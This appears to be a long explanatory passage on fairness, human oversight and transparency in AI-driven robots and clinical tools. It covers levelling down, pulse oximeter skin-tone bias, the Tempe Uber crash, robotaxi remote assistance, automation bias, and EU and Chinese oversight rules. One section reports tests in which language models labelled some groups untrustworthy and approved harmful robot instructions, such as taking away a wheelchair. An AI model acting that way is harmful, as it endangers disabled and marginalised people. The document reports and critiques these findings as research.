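Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term *levelling down* for achieving equality by making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Suppose a detector misses 2% of adults and 6% of children. Over 9,000 encounters with adults and 1,000 with children, it misses 180 adults and 60 children. If the developer degrades it until it misses 6% of both groups, it satisfies parity, but it now misses 540 adults and still misses 60 children.

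Automated training can narrow the gap between groups by making a model worse for the group it serves better, which no sensible developer would do by hand. Developers often add a penalty for the difference between groups to the quantity that training minimises. The model can reduce this penalty by getting better at detecting children or worse at detecting adults, and getting worse is usually easier. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the result as "fairness achieved by breaking the system".

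Their objection doesn't apply to every loss for the better-off group. If the robot devotes more of its computing power to the lower part of the image, it might miss 3% of adults instead of 2%, but 4% of children instead of 6%. The same change makes detection worse for adults and better for children, so this is a real trade-off and people can reasonably disagree about it.

### The egalitarian reply

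Egalitarians can reply that equality is one value among several. The philosopher Larry Temkin, for example, holds that an equal outcome can be better in one respect even if it is worse overall. On this view, the detector that misses 6% of everyone is better in one respect, because it doesn't leave children with less protection than adults. That doesn't justify using the detector, and Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that egalitarians who also care about people's welfare would reject most levelling down too.

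A more practical reply is that shared risk creates pressure for improvement. If hospital managers were as likely to be hit as visiting children, they might get the detector fixed sooner. But the detector would certainly miss 360 more adults in exchange for an improvement that might not happen. The hospital can also create the same pressure, without injuring anyone, by withdrawing the robot until it detects children reliably. This is also a form of levelling down, since everyone loses the deliveries, but it is much more acceptable because they lose only a convenience.

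Mittelstadt and colleagues don't rule out levelling down in every case. They argue that anyone who does it needs evidence that the benefits outweigh the harm, and that developers of fair machine learning don't usually collect such evidence.

### Other rules for choosing a detector

Suppose the developer can choose among four versions of the detector, and 10% of the people the robot meets are children.

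| Version | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference | Missed per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 240 |
| W | 6% | 6% | 0 | 600 |
| X | 3% | 4% | 1 point | 310 |
| Y | 1.5% | 5% | 3.5 points | 185 |

A rule that minimises the difference selects W, the worst of the four. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, which set a minimum level of performance for every group. If the developer requires the detector to miss no more than 5% of any group, X and Y both pass. *Max-min fairness* protects the worst-off group, so it selects X, which misses only 4% of children.

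A *no-harm* rule selects Y because it is the only new version that helps one group without making the other worse off. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses a rule of this kind, in which the new model's error may not exceed the old model's in any group.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "levelling up" is a family of rules, because someone still has to decide which measure must reach the minimum. In lending, it could be the approval rate or the true positive rate. The paper also warns that equalising the share of people in each group who have enough can lower that share in every group. Similarly, a fixed minimum doesn't stop a developer from making a group worse off, as long as that group stays above the minimum.

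Showing that every group reaches the minimum also takes a lot of data. The delivery robot's detector missed 6 of 40 wheelchair users, or 15%, but the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 30%. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300 independent cases without a miss for each group to show a miss rate of at most 1%. Li and colleagues had labels for 20,115 pedestrians, but only 591 were children.

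Tan and colleagues' results suggest that developers should try ordinary improvements before specialised fairness methods. They tested a dozen methods for reducing bias on seven image datasets, including faces and skin lesions. Many of the methods didn't reliably beat a well-tuned model trained in the ordinary way. One kind of *data augmentation*, which trains the model on altered copies of its images, consistently reduced differences between groups without lowering overall performance. Larger models were only slightly fairer than smaller ones. None of the datasets covered pedestrian detection for vehicles, so it isn't certain that the same methods would help there.

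### Comparing risk instead of misses

The choice between X and Y depends on facts that aren't in the table. Over 10,000 encounters, X misses 10 fewer children than Y but 135 more adults. Anyone choosing between them needs to know how often a miss leads to a collision and how badly the collision injures someone. A safety engineer would estimate the risk to each group:

risk = exposure × miss rate × chance of collision after a miss × severity

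The following figures are invented for a hospital with several delivery robots. Here, exposure is the number of times a robot heads towards someone in the group, and severity is the average number of days a person needs to recover.

| | Adults on foot | Children | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters per year | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Miss rate | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| Collisions per miss | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 |
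| Recovery days per collision | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Recovery days per year | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Recovery days per 10,000 encounters | 0.5 | 6 | 60 |

Wheelchair users are the most likely to be hit when the detector misses them, because the laser scanner's beam passes under their footrests and they can't step aside. The detector misses them 7.5 times as often as it misses adults on foot, but each encounter is 120 times as risky for them.

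The estimates also help the hospital compare remedies. If the developer halved the miss rate for wheelchair users, the hospital would avoid 15 recovery days a year. A second scanner at footrest height might reduce wheelchair users' collisions to 1 in 2,000 misses, which would avoid about 26 days. The second scanner wouldn't change the detector's miss rates, so comparing those rates would show no improvement in fairness. Equalising the rates by raising the miss rate for adults to 6% would add 10 recovery days and prevent none.

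However, annual totals can mislead. Children have the lowest total in the table, but only because few of them visit. A child who does visit faces 12 times as much risk per encounter as an adult. Low exposure can also result from unfairness. If wheelchair users start avoiding a corridor because the robots frighten them, their estimated risk falls even though they are worse off. The hospital should also look at the risk per encounter and check whether people have changed their routes.

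The severity figures also involve a value judgment. Measuring severity in recovery days ranks a broken hip above a bruise, but it doesn't determine whether a day of a child's life should count the same as a day of an adult's. Before the robot is in use, developers can also only roughly estimate the chance of a collision after a miss. They can vary the estimates and check whether the remedies' ranking changes. In this example, the second scanner remains the better choice unless it leaves more than 1 collision per 500 misses.

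### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

Some of the best evidence of unequal errors comes from pulse oximeters. An oximeter shines two wavelengths of light through a finger and estimates the blood's *oxygen saturation*, the percentage of its haemoglobin that carries oxygen. The oximeter is a sensor, not an AI system, but software that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse often uses its readings. Errors in the readings can then carry over into the warnings, even if the model processes every reading the same way.

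*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had given to patients at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. The study, called EXAKT, compared 11,018 oximeter readings from 903 critically ill adults in 24 intensive care units with blood samples taken at the same moment. The researchers measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity.

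At the same true saturation, the oximeters read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average in patients with dark skin than in patients with light skin, but the difference in missed cases was much larger. The home scheme didn't tell patients to seek help if their reading was above 94%. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters still read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases with light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% with dark skin, depending on the model. The rate for dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high.

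A small average difference can have such a large effect because many patients are close to the threshold. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91% and the alarm sounds at 92% or below. An oximeter that reads 0.6 points too high shows 91.6% and triggers the alarm, but one that reads 1.5 points too high shows 92.5% and does not.

The standard accuracy measure barely registers this difference. It is called *accuracy root mean square*, and it is the square root of the average squared error:

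*A*_rms = √(average of (reading − true value)²)

This measure combines the consistent error, or bias, with the random error of individual readings. If the random error has a standard deviation of 2 points and follows a normal distribution, the two oximeters compare as follows:

| | Bias of +0.6 points | Bias of +1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading when the true value is 91% | 91.6% | 92.5% |
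| Readings above 92%, so no alarm | 42% | 60% |
| *A*_rms | 2.1 points | 2.5 points |

Both oximeters would meet a limit of 3 points, although one misses low oxygen far more often. Squaring also removes the direction of the error. An oximeter that reads 1 point too low in light skin and 1 point too high in dark skin can have the same *A*_rms for both skin tones, but it is much more likely to miss low oxygen in dark skin. In EXAKT, *A*_rms showed no consistent pattern across skin tones.

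Both parts of equalized odds have a clear meaning here, because every false alarm concerns a particular patient. The oximeters raised fewer false alarms for low oxygen in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin. A false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment, but a missed case may delay urgent treatment, so equal overall accuracy would not make the two groups equally safe.

Raising the alarm threshold for everyone would catch more cases in both groups but would also cause more false alarms. A separate threshold for darker skin would be hard to set, because the error depends on the oximeter model and the patient's saturation. Martin and colleagues say they can't derive a single clinical rule from their results. They recommend looking at trends and other signs as well as single readings.

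The patients in the study were critically ill, and such patients often have poor blood flow to their fingers, which makes the effect of skin tone worse. The errors may therefore be smaller in people at home. The researchers didn't test hospital-grade oximeters. They also kept the readings out of treatment decisions, so the study didn't measure whether the errors harmed anyone.

### What regulators require of oximeters

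Only some oximeters read higher in darker skin. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) compared 34 oximeters on healthy adults whose blood oxygen the researchers lowered in a laboratory. Eleven of the oximeters read higher in people with dark skin. The study could have missed a difference in some of the other 23, because its main results used groups of only 24 people per device.

| Requirements | Oximeters that passed |
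|---|---|
| 2017 international standard (*A*_rms of at most 4 points) | 28 of 34 |
| 2013 FDA guidance (*A*_rms of at most 3 points) | 22 of 34 |
| Expected new international standard, with a limit on differences by skin tone | 21 of 34 |
| Expected new FDA guidance, with a limit on differences by skin tone | 1 of 34 |

The last result doesn't show that 33 of the oximeters are unfair. More of them passed when the researchers used larger groups, and 18 could pass or fail depending on which participants they happened to include.

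The FDA's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends studies with at least 150 participants and 3,000 pairs of readings, with at least a quarter of the participants in each of three skin tone groups. According to Martin and colleagues, the current international standard, which is being revised, requires only ten participants and has no rule about skin tone.

In the range of saturations that EXAKT covered, even the stricter draft would accept a difference in bias of 1.5 points between people with very different skin tones. That is near the top of the range that Martin and colleagues found, and differences of that size went with large differences in missed cases, so regulators may need a stricter limit. They could also limit missed cases in each group, since those are what put patients in danger.

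The FDA hasn't finalized the draft yet. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency made finishing it a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, meaning it will do so if resources permit. Until then, the 2013 guidance still applies, according to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page.

### Robots that use language models

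A robot can also discriminate when its sensors work perfectly. If a language model decides whom the robot approaches or helps, the robot can act on prejudices in the model's training data.

In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models to plan a robot's route through a scanned building. The robot had to deliver a confidential document about maternity, holiday or sick leave to one of two staff members, whose offices were equally far away. The instructions described them as Tom, who was 25 and Asian, and Mary, who was 55 and American. Over 100 runs, the models consistently chose Mary, so she would have received all the work.

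This experiment can't show why the models chose Mary, because she differed from Tom in age, sex and origin and was also second on the list. A better test would change one detail at a time and swap the order. The models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1, are also several generations old.

Liu and colleagues then randomly altered the personal details before the models received them. The more randomness they added, the more evenly the models divided the work. This remedy makes sense for deliveries, because a robot doesn't need someone's age to bring them a document. It would be dangerous for collision avoidance, where the robot should detect a child or a wheelchair user so that it can slow down earlier. A robot's camera may also capture the details that the software has removed from the text. The researchers accept that hiding group information can make decisions worse when the task depends on it,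 as in medical care.

In 2025, Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues published broader tests of language models as decision-makers for robots. They asked the models how a robot should treat people who differed in characteristics such as disability, nationality and religion. Some answers were openly discriminatory. For instance, models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". A security robot that relied on such an answer might follow or stop people who had done nothing wrong.

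Hundt and colleagues also asked models whether a robot should carry out various harmful instructions, including taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. Every model they tested approved at least one instruction. The researchers tested only the models' written answers, without connecting them to a moving robot, so the results don't show how often a finished product would do these things. Newer models may also refuse more often. But if a model did approve taking away a mobility aid, the delivery robot's laser scanner might not prevent the harm, because a robot can move an empty wheelchair away from a patient's bedside slowly and without touching anyone.

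## Human oversight and the time to intervene

A nurse could stop the delivery robot from taking a patient's wheelchair away if she noticed in time and knew which button to press. *Human oversight* is any arrangement that lets a person monitor, limit or overrule an AI system. The person can approve each decision before the system acts on it, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or set limits in advance on what it may do. Researchers often call approval "human in the loop" and supervision "human on the loop".

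### Why approval and supervision strain in motion

A loan officer can spend an hour on an application, and the applicant's situation normally won't change in that time. A robot arm that receives 20 commands per second would need 72,000 approvals an hour if a person had to approve each one. People can approve larger steps instead, such as a whole delivery, but then a delivery robot decides by itself how close to pass someone in the corridor.

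Supervision is difficult because the machine keeps moving while the person reacts. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres per second, so it travels about 28 metres if the driver needs two seconds to take over. Braking to a stop at 7 metres per second squared takes another 14 metres.

| Machine | Distance covered in 2 seconds | In 6 seconds | In 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot at 1 metre per second | 2 m | 6 m | 20 m |
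| Car at 50 km/h | 28 m | 83 m | 278 m |
| Car at 110 km/h | 61 m | 183 m | 611 m |

Two seconds is quick for a driver taking over from an automated car. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers who were reading took a median of about 6 seconds to take control after the car's prompt, and the slowest took about 21. They had no reason to hurry because there was no emergency, but a designer still has to allow for slow people as well as typical ones.

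A supervisor can't replace automatic protection, even when the delivery robot is moving at walking pace. The robot can stop by itself within 0.8 metres for a stationary obstacle, but it would travel 2 metres before a fairly alert person pressed the button.

### What an overseer needs

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act. Operators also need skill. A nurse overseeing a robot, for example, has to see what it is doing, have enough time to respond, know how to stop it safely, and have both permission to stop it and a working control.

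An overseer needs all four at once. If each were present in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, all four would be present in only about 66%.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had installed its own self-driving software in a Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Federal investigators reconstructed the last seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board.)

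| Seconds from impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down to where she had put her phone |
| −5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| −5.2 to −1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her past movement at each change | Still looking down |
| −1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
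| −1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| −0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
| −0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |
| +0.7 | No longer in control | Brakes |

Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the software didn't alert her when one began. Uber also kept the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever its software was driving. Five months earlier, according to Streetsblog USA, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

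The operator had the authority to take over at any moment, and the investigators ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge as a factor. Whether she had enough time depended on where she was looking. If she had noticed the woman three seconds before impact, when the car was about 56 metres away, and had taken 1.5 seconds to react, she would have stopped after about 52 metres at the deceleration the police judged possible on that road. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

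An operator who relied on alerts could not have stopped in time. Earlier in the drive, the operator had taken control three seconds after the software warned her that it was disengaging. With the same reaction time, she would have needed a warning about 4.3 seconds before impact to stop, but the warning came only 0.2 seconds before. Even an alert issued when the software recognised the emergency would have come about three seconds too late.

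Her job was therefore to watch the road continuously, without help, on a route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the software. But they also described such distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it usually works, and found that Uber had done too little to counter it.

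### Remote help for robotaxis

Most robotaxis have no operator on board, but staff elsewhere can help them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a Senate investigation of seven American companies, which found that these staff generally leave steering, braking and accelerating to the car's software. The car requests help when it can't proceed or its software is uncertain how to, and the staff member answers a question, approves a plan or suggests one.

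Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo told Congress that its ordinary remote staff "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a special Waymo team in the United States, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car.

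Remote staff see the road slightly late. Waymo reported average one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. A question to the Philippines and its answer therefore spend half a second in transit. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time, and the person also needs time to think. These delays matter little when the car is waiting at a blocked lane, but they mean that remote advice cannot be relied on to prevent a collision with a pedestrian who steps into the road.

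Time also runs short when many cars need help at once. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. More than 1,500 of its cars had stalled during the San Francisco power cut two months earlier. If 70 people had to help 1,500 cars and each car took two minutes, the last one would wait more than 40 minutes.

Markey's office particularly criticises the qualifications of Waymo's remote workers. About half of them are overseas, and Waymo requires those workers to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. The concern is reasonable where traffic rules differ, though a licence is only weak evidence that someone can judge a scene through a car's cameras.

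All seven companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. However, the NTSB found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. A car can reject advice that conflicts with its sensor data, but it often requests help because it can't interpret that data.

None of the companies would disclose how often their staff intervene. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for delays, qualifications, location and reporting. Remote assistance helps get a stuck car moving again, but nothing published suggests that it prevents collisions.

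### A doctor reading a recommendation

Doctors often follow wrong advice from AI, a tendency known as *automation bias*, even though they seem to meet all four conditions. A doctor who reads an AI recommendation can see the scan, usually has minutes instead of seconds to decide, has trained for years, and can overrule the software.

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists were right 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 20% and 46%.

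Training in AI may not be enough to prevent this. In a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their average score was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the whole difference came from those three cases, the bad advice lowered scores on them by an average of about 23 percentage points. The trial was small and involved no real patients, so it is stronger evidence that bad advice worsens diagnosis than of how large the effect would be in a clinic.

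Doctors may also lose the skill that oversight depends on. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to help find polyps during colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel). They looked only at examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

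This was an observational study, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. The centres were busier afterwards, and doctors who used the software in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the original rate without it. Unless the software was useless or harmful, that suggests the patients or working conditions had changed too. The result justifies testing for loss of skill, but it doesn't establish how much skill the doctors lost.

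Despite these findings, doctors and software can work well together. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers without raising more false alarms. A hospital can get better results on average even if its doctors remain poor at catching the software's mistakes. This is acceptable if the mistakes are rare, but it means the hospital can't treat the doctor as an independent second check. A doctor who records her own diagnosis before seeing the software's gives a more independent opinion, but this takes some of the time the software was supposed to save.

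### Essential safeguard or moral crumple zone

Supporters of human oversight argue that people can notice dangers the designers did not anticipate. A laser scanner enforces a minimum distance, but it takes a nurse to recognise that the robot is removing something a patient needs. In Tempe, the operator was also the only remaining protection in an emergency that required hard braking. Removing her without changing anything else would have made the car more dangerous.

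The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more sceptical. In a 2019 article, Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can become a *moral crumple zone*, taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest person similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

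Supporters can reply that the operator did have control, since she could have braked if she had been watching the road. They can also say that unfair blame is a reason to give overseers better tools and hold companies responsible as well, rather than to do without overseers.

Critics can answer that the lapse was predictable. If most people's attention drifts when they watch a machine that nearly always works, a company that depends on perfect attention has designed a system that will fail. An overseer can also give everyone else a false sense of security. Uber's software, for example, held back its brakes partly because a person was there to press the pedal. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a speaker named Walter complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it.

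Both sides have a point about Tempe, because the operator could have prevented the crash, but Uber made it less likely that she would. Elish's criticism is strongest when the overseer had no real chance to intervene, as when someone learns of a danger 0.2 seconds before impact. Before anyone gets hurt, a company can find out what share of dangerous situations a typical overseer would stop, and it should rely on oversight only for that share.

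### Making oversight work for machines

The most dependable adaptation is to have people make decisions when they have time to think. Hospital managers can limit the delivery robot to half a metre per second on the children's ward and ban it from intensive care. The robot's controller then enforces those limits without waiting for anyone to react. Managers can also require a person's approval at a few points where the robot can wait safely, such as before it enters an operating area. Limits like these don't help with dangers nobody anticipated, so people still need a way to intervene.

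A machine that may need a person to take over should alert them early. The UN regulation for automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds after a takeover request before the car begins to stop by itself. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 139 metres in that time. Ten seconds would have been enough for most of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment but not the slowest, so the car also needs a fallback for when nobody responds. A machine can only give 10 seconds' warning of events it can predict, such as the end of a motorway, so it has to handle sudden events, such as a child running into the road, without human help.

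Stop controls have to suit the machine, because a sudden loss of power can topple a two-legged robot and a frozen arm can keep someone's hand trapped. A remote stop button can work by regularly sending the robot a signal that permits it to keep running, so that if the network fails, the signal stops arriving and the robot starts its fallback.

Finally, developers can measure whether interventions succeed. The number of interventions is a poor measure by itself, because a low number can mean that the machine rarely needs help or that the supervisor rarely notices. The useful figure is the share of situations needing an intervention in which the person prevented the harm:

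rate of harm = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − intervention success rate)

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots would cause 20 injuries a year without human intervention. A supervisor who prevents 90% of them reduces the total to two a year, while one who prevents 50% reduces it to ten.

A developer can estimate the success rate by staging hazards without telling the supervisor when they will occur. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If the supervisor stops 45 of 50 staged hazards, the success rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 78% to 97%. Developers should run the tests both at the start of a shift and late in it, because attention fades. They should also count interventions that cause harm. In an earlier incident that the NTSB lists, an Uber operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

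### What the EU and China require

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the July 2026 wording of the EU AI Act's article on human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Requiring a safe state suits physical machines well, because cutting their power may not be safe. The act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle rules.

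China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines for research on intelligent robots on 30 November 2026. They call for mechanisms for manual intervention and transfer of control, so that people can suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation (Xinhua, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development*, 2026). For highly autonomous robots that keep learning, developers should also define which decisions the robot may make alone and at which points it needs human confirmation (温, *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, Xinhua, 2026, in Chinese).

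| | Article 14 | Chinese guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, but the AI Act applies only in part so far | For reference |
| Stopping | Halt in a safe state | Suspend, adjust or terminate |
| Handing over control | Power to intervene and override, with no separate rule on transfer | A mechanism for transferring control |
| Human confirmation | By two people, for some biometric identification | At set points, for highly autonomous robots |
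| Threats to oversight | Over-reliance by people | Learning that takes a robot beyond human supervision |

The AI Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Chinese guidelines are a reference for researchers, according to 谷's report for the People's Daily, *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* (2026).

The Chinese text is more specific than Article 14 about handing over control and less specific about the overseer's understanding. But Article 14 requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on AI output. That requirement is probably too weak, since the doctors in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output and still followed bad advice.

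In an interview with 刘 (2026) in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, Nankai University researcher Li Tao describes oversight under the guidelines as a practical ability to understand, judge and intervene. That is a better standard than requiring only that a control exist, which the Tempe car would have met because it had a working brake pedal and steering wheel and its operator could take over at any time. Article 14 sets no minimum warning time, and press accounts of the Chinese guidelines mention none, but the UN's lane-keeping rule shows that regulators can set one for a particular kind of machine.

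## Transparency, accountability and privacy

People need information about a machine to oversee it or to investigate it after an accident. Researchers and regulators use the word *transparency* for three kinds of information. An *explanation* gives the reasons for one output, such as why a detector reported a person. *Disclosure* is information about what a system can and cannot do, given to people before they rely on it. A *record* lets investigators reconstruct an event.

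AI researchers have worked mostly on explanations. But when a machine injures someone, an explanation of one output often reveals little about the cause.

### A fault that no single explanation shows

Many explanation methods divide a model's score among the parts of its input. One popular method, SHAP, makes the shares add up:

*f*(*x*) = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁ + … + *φ*ₙ

Here *f*(*x*) is the score for input *x*, *φ*₀ is the model's average score, and every other *φ* is the contribution of one part of the input. Suppose the delivery robot's detector gives an image a score of 0.9 for containing a person, and the detector's average score is 0.2. The person's torso might contribute 0.4, their legs 0.2 and the handrail behind them 0.1.

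Suppose the robot bumps into a visitor who is crossing the corridor at 1.2 metres per second. The explanation of the detector's score shows that it recognised her mainly from her torso and legs, as it should. The planner chose a path with 40 centimetres of clearance, and the motors followed it accurately. But the image took 0.4 seconds to reach the planner, and by then she had moved 48 centimetres. The explanation doesn't include the age of the image.

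Yang and colleagues describe how an early error can spread by changing the inputs and internal state of later stages. In the Cruise crash, for example, the software misjudged the pedestrian's position, which led the car to pull over. The software never classified her visible legs, so there was no classification to explain. Engineers could have asked why the detector's score was low, but only after working out which images to examine.

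Replaying the event with one thing changed is usually more informative. If engineers remove the 0.4-second delay and the planner then leaves enough room, they have good evidence that the delay caused the collision. Once the machine moves differently than it did in the original event, the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have captured, and the engineers need a simulation.

### Saying what a machine can and cannot do

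Disclosure lets people change how they use a machine. If the robot's maker says that the laser scanner's beam passes under wheelchair footrests, the hospital can ask for a second scanner without needing to understand the detector. Useful disclosure would also include the robot's stopping distance with a full cabinet, its detector's miss rates by group and the limits of its operating domain. Some of this information has to be kept current, because a brake that met its specification in January may be worn by June.

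Similarly, doctors can compare a patient with the people in a model's training data even if nobody can explain the model (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*). They can do this only if the developer describes that data.

### Whether doctors need explanations

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in The Lancet Digital Health that current explanation methods give doctors false hope. A heat map may show that a model relied on part of a lung, but not whether it responded to a sign of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant, such as the texture of the image. The doctor has to guess, and may assume the model used the same feature she would. Ghassemi and colleagues accepted that explanations can help developers find faults across many cases, but for decisions about individual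 patients they preferred thorough validation, including tests on data from outside the developer's hospital.

Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises a related argument by Boris Babic and colleagues. They warn of "ersatz understanding", in which an after-the-fact explanation makes people wrongly think they understand the model better.

Critics of mandatory explanations also point out that doctors prescribe drugs such as lithium without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. One reply is that a drug's effects carry over to a new hospital more reliably than a model's accuracy does. Blackman and Veerapen answer that any loss of accuracy at a new hospital is a problem with the model and its training data, and that a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation.

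Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that a hospital can demand both validation and explanation rather than choosing between them. They accept Ghassemi's point about explanations of image models, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. But a patient's glucose level has meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it was a sensible reason for a warning. Explanations can also expose a clinically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

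Ethicists remain divided on whether explainability is an ethical requirement for AI decision support systems in healthcare. Of 44 publications in the review *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, 27 argued that it isn't and 17 that it is.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) identifies 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers.

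The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports positive effects on decisions in 23 of 34 studies, but some of those effects came from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. In one study that the review counts as positive, neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

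Only 6 of the 51 studies in that review explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the AI got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases it had misclassified. In both studies that found a benefit, the software was designed to make doctors question its advice.

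The best recent evidence that explanations help users comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, now an old model. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

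Some of the 7.2 points may reflect better answers instead of better explanations. GPT-4 was right in 16 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it didn't. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this. But in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

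Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice don't clearly support their suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the answer alone. With a list of five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified, they followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases.

Individual doctors can also react very differently to explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of foetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days working alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with both the estimate and an explanation, compared with 9.4 days for the model alone. The improvement from adding explanations could easily be due to chance. Some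 clinicians did worse with explanations, and nothing known about them beforehand predicted who would.

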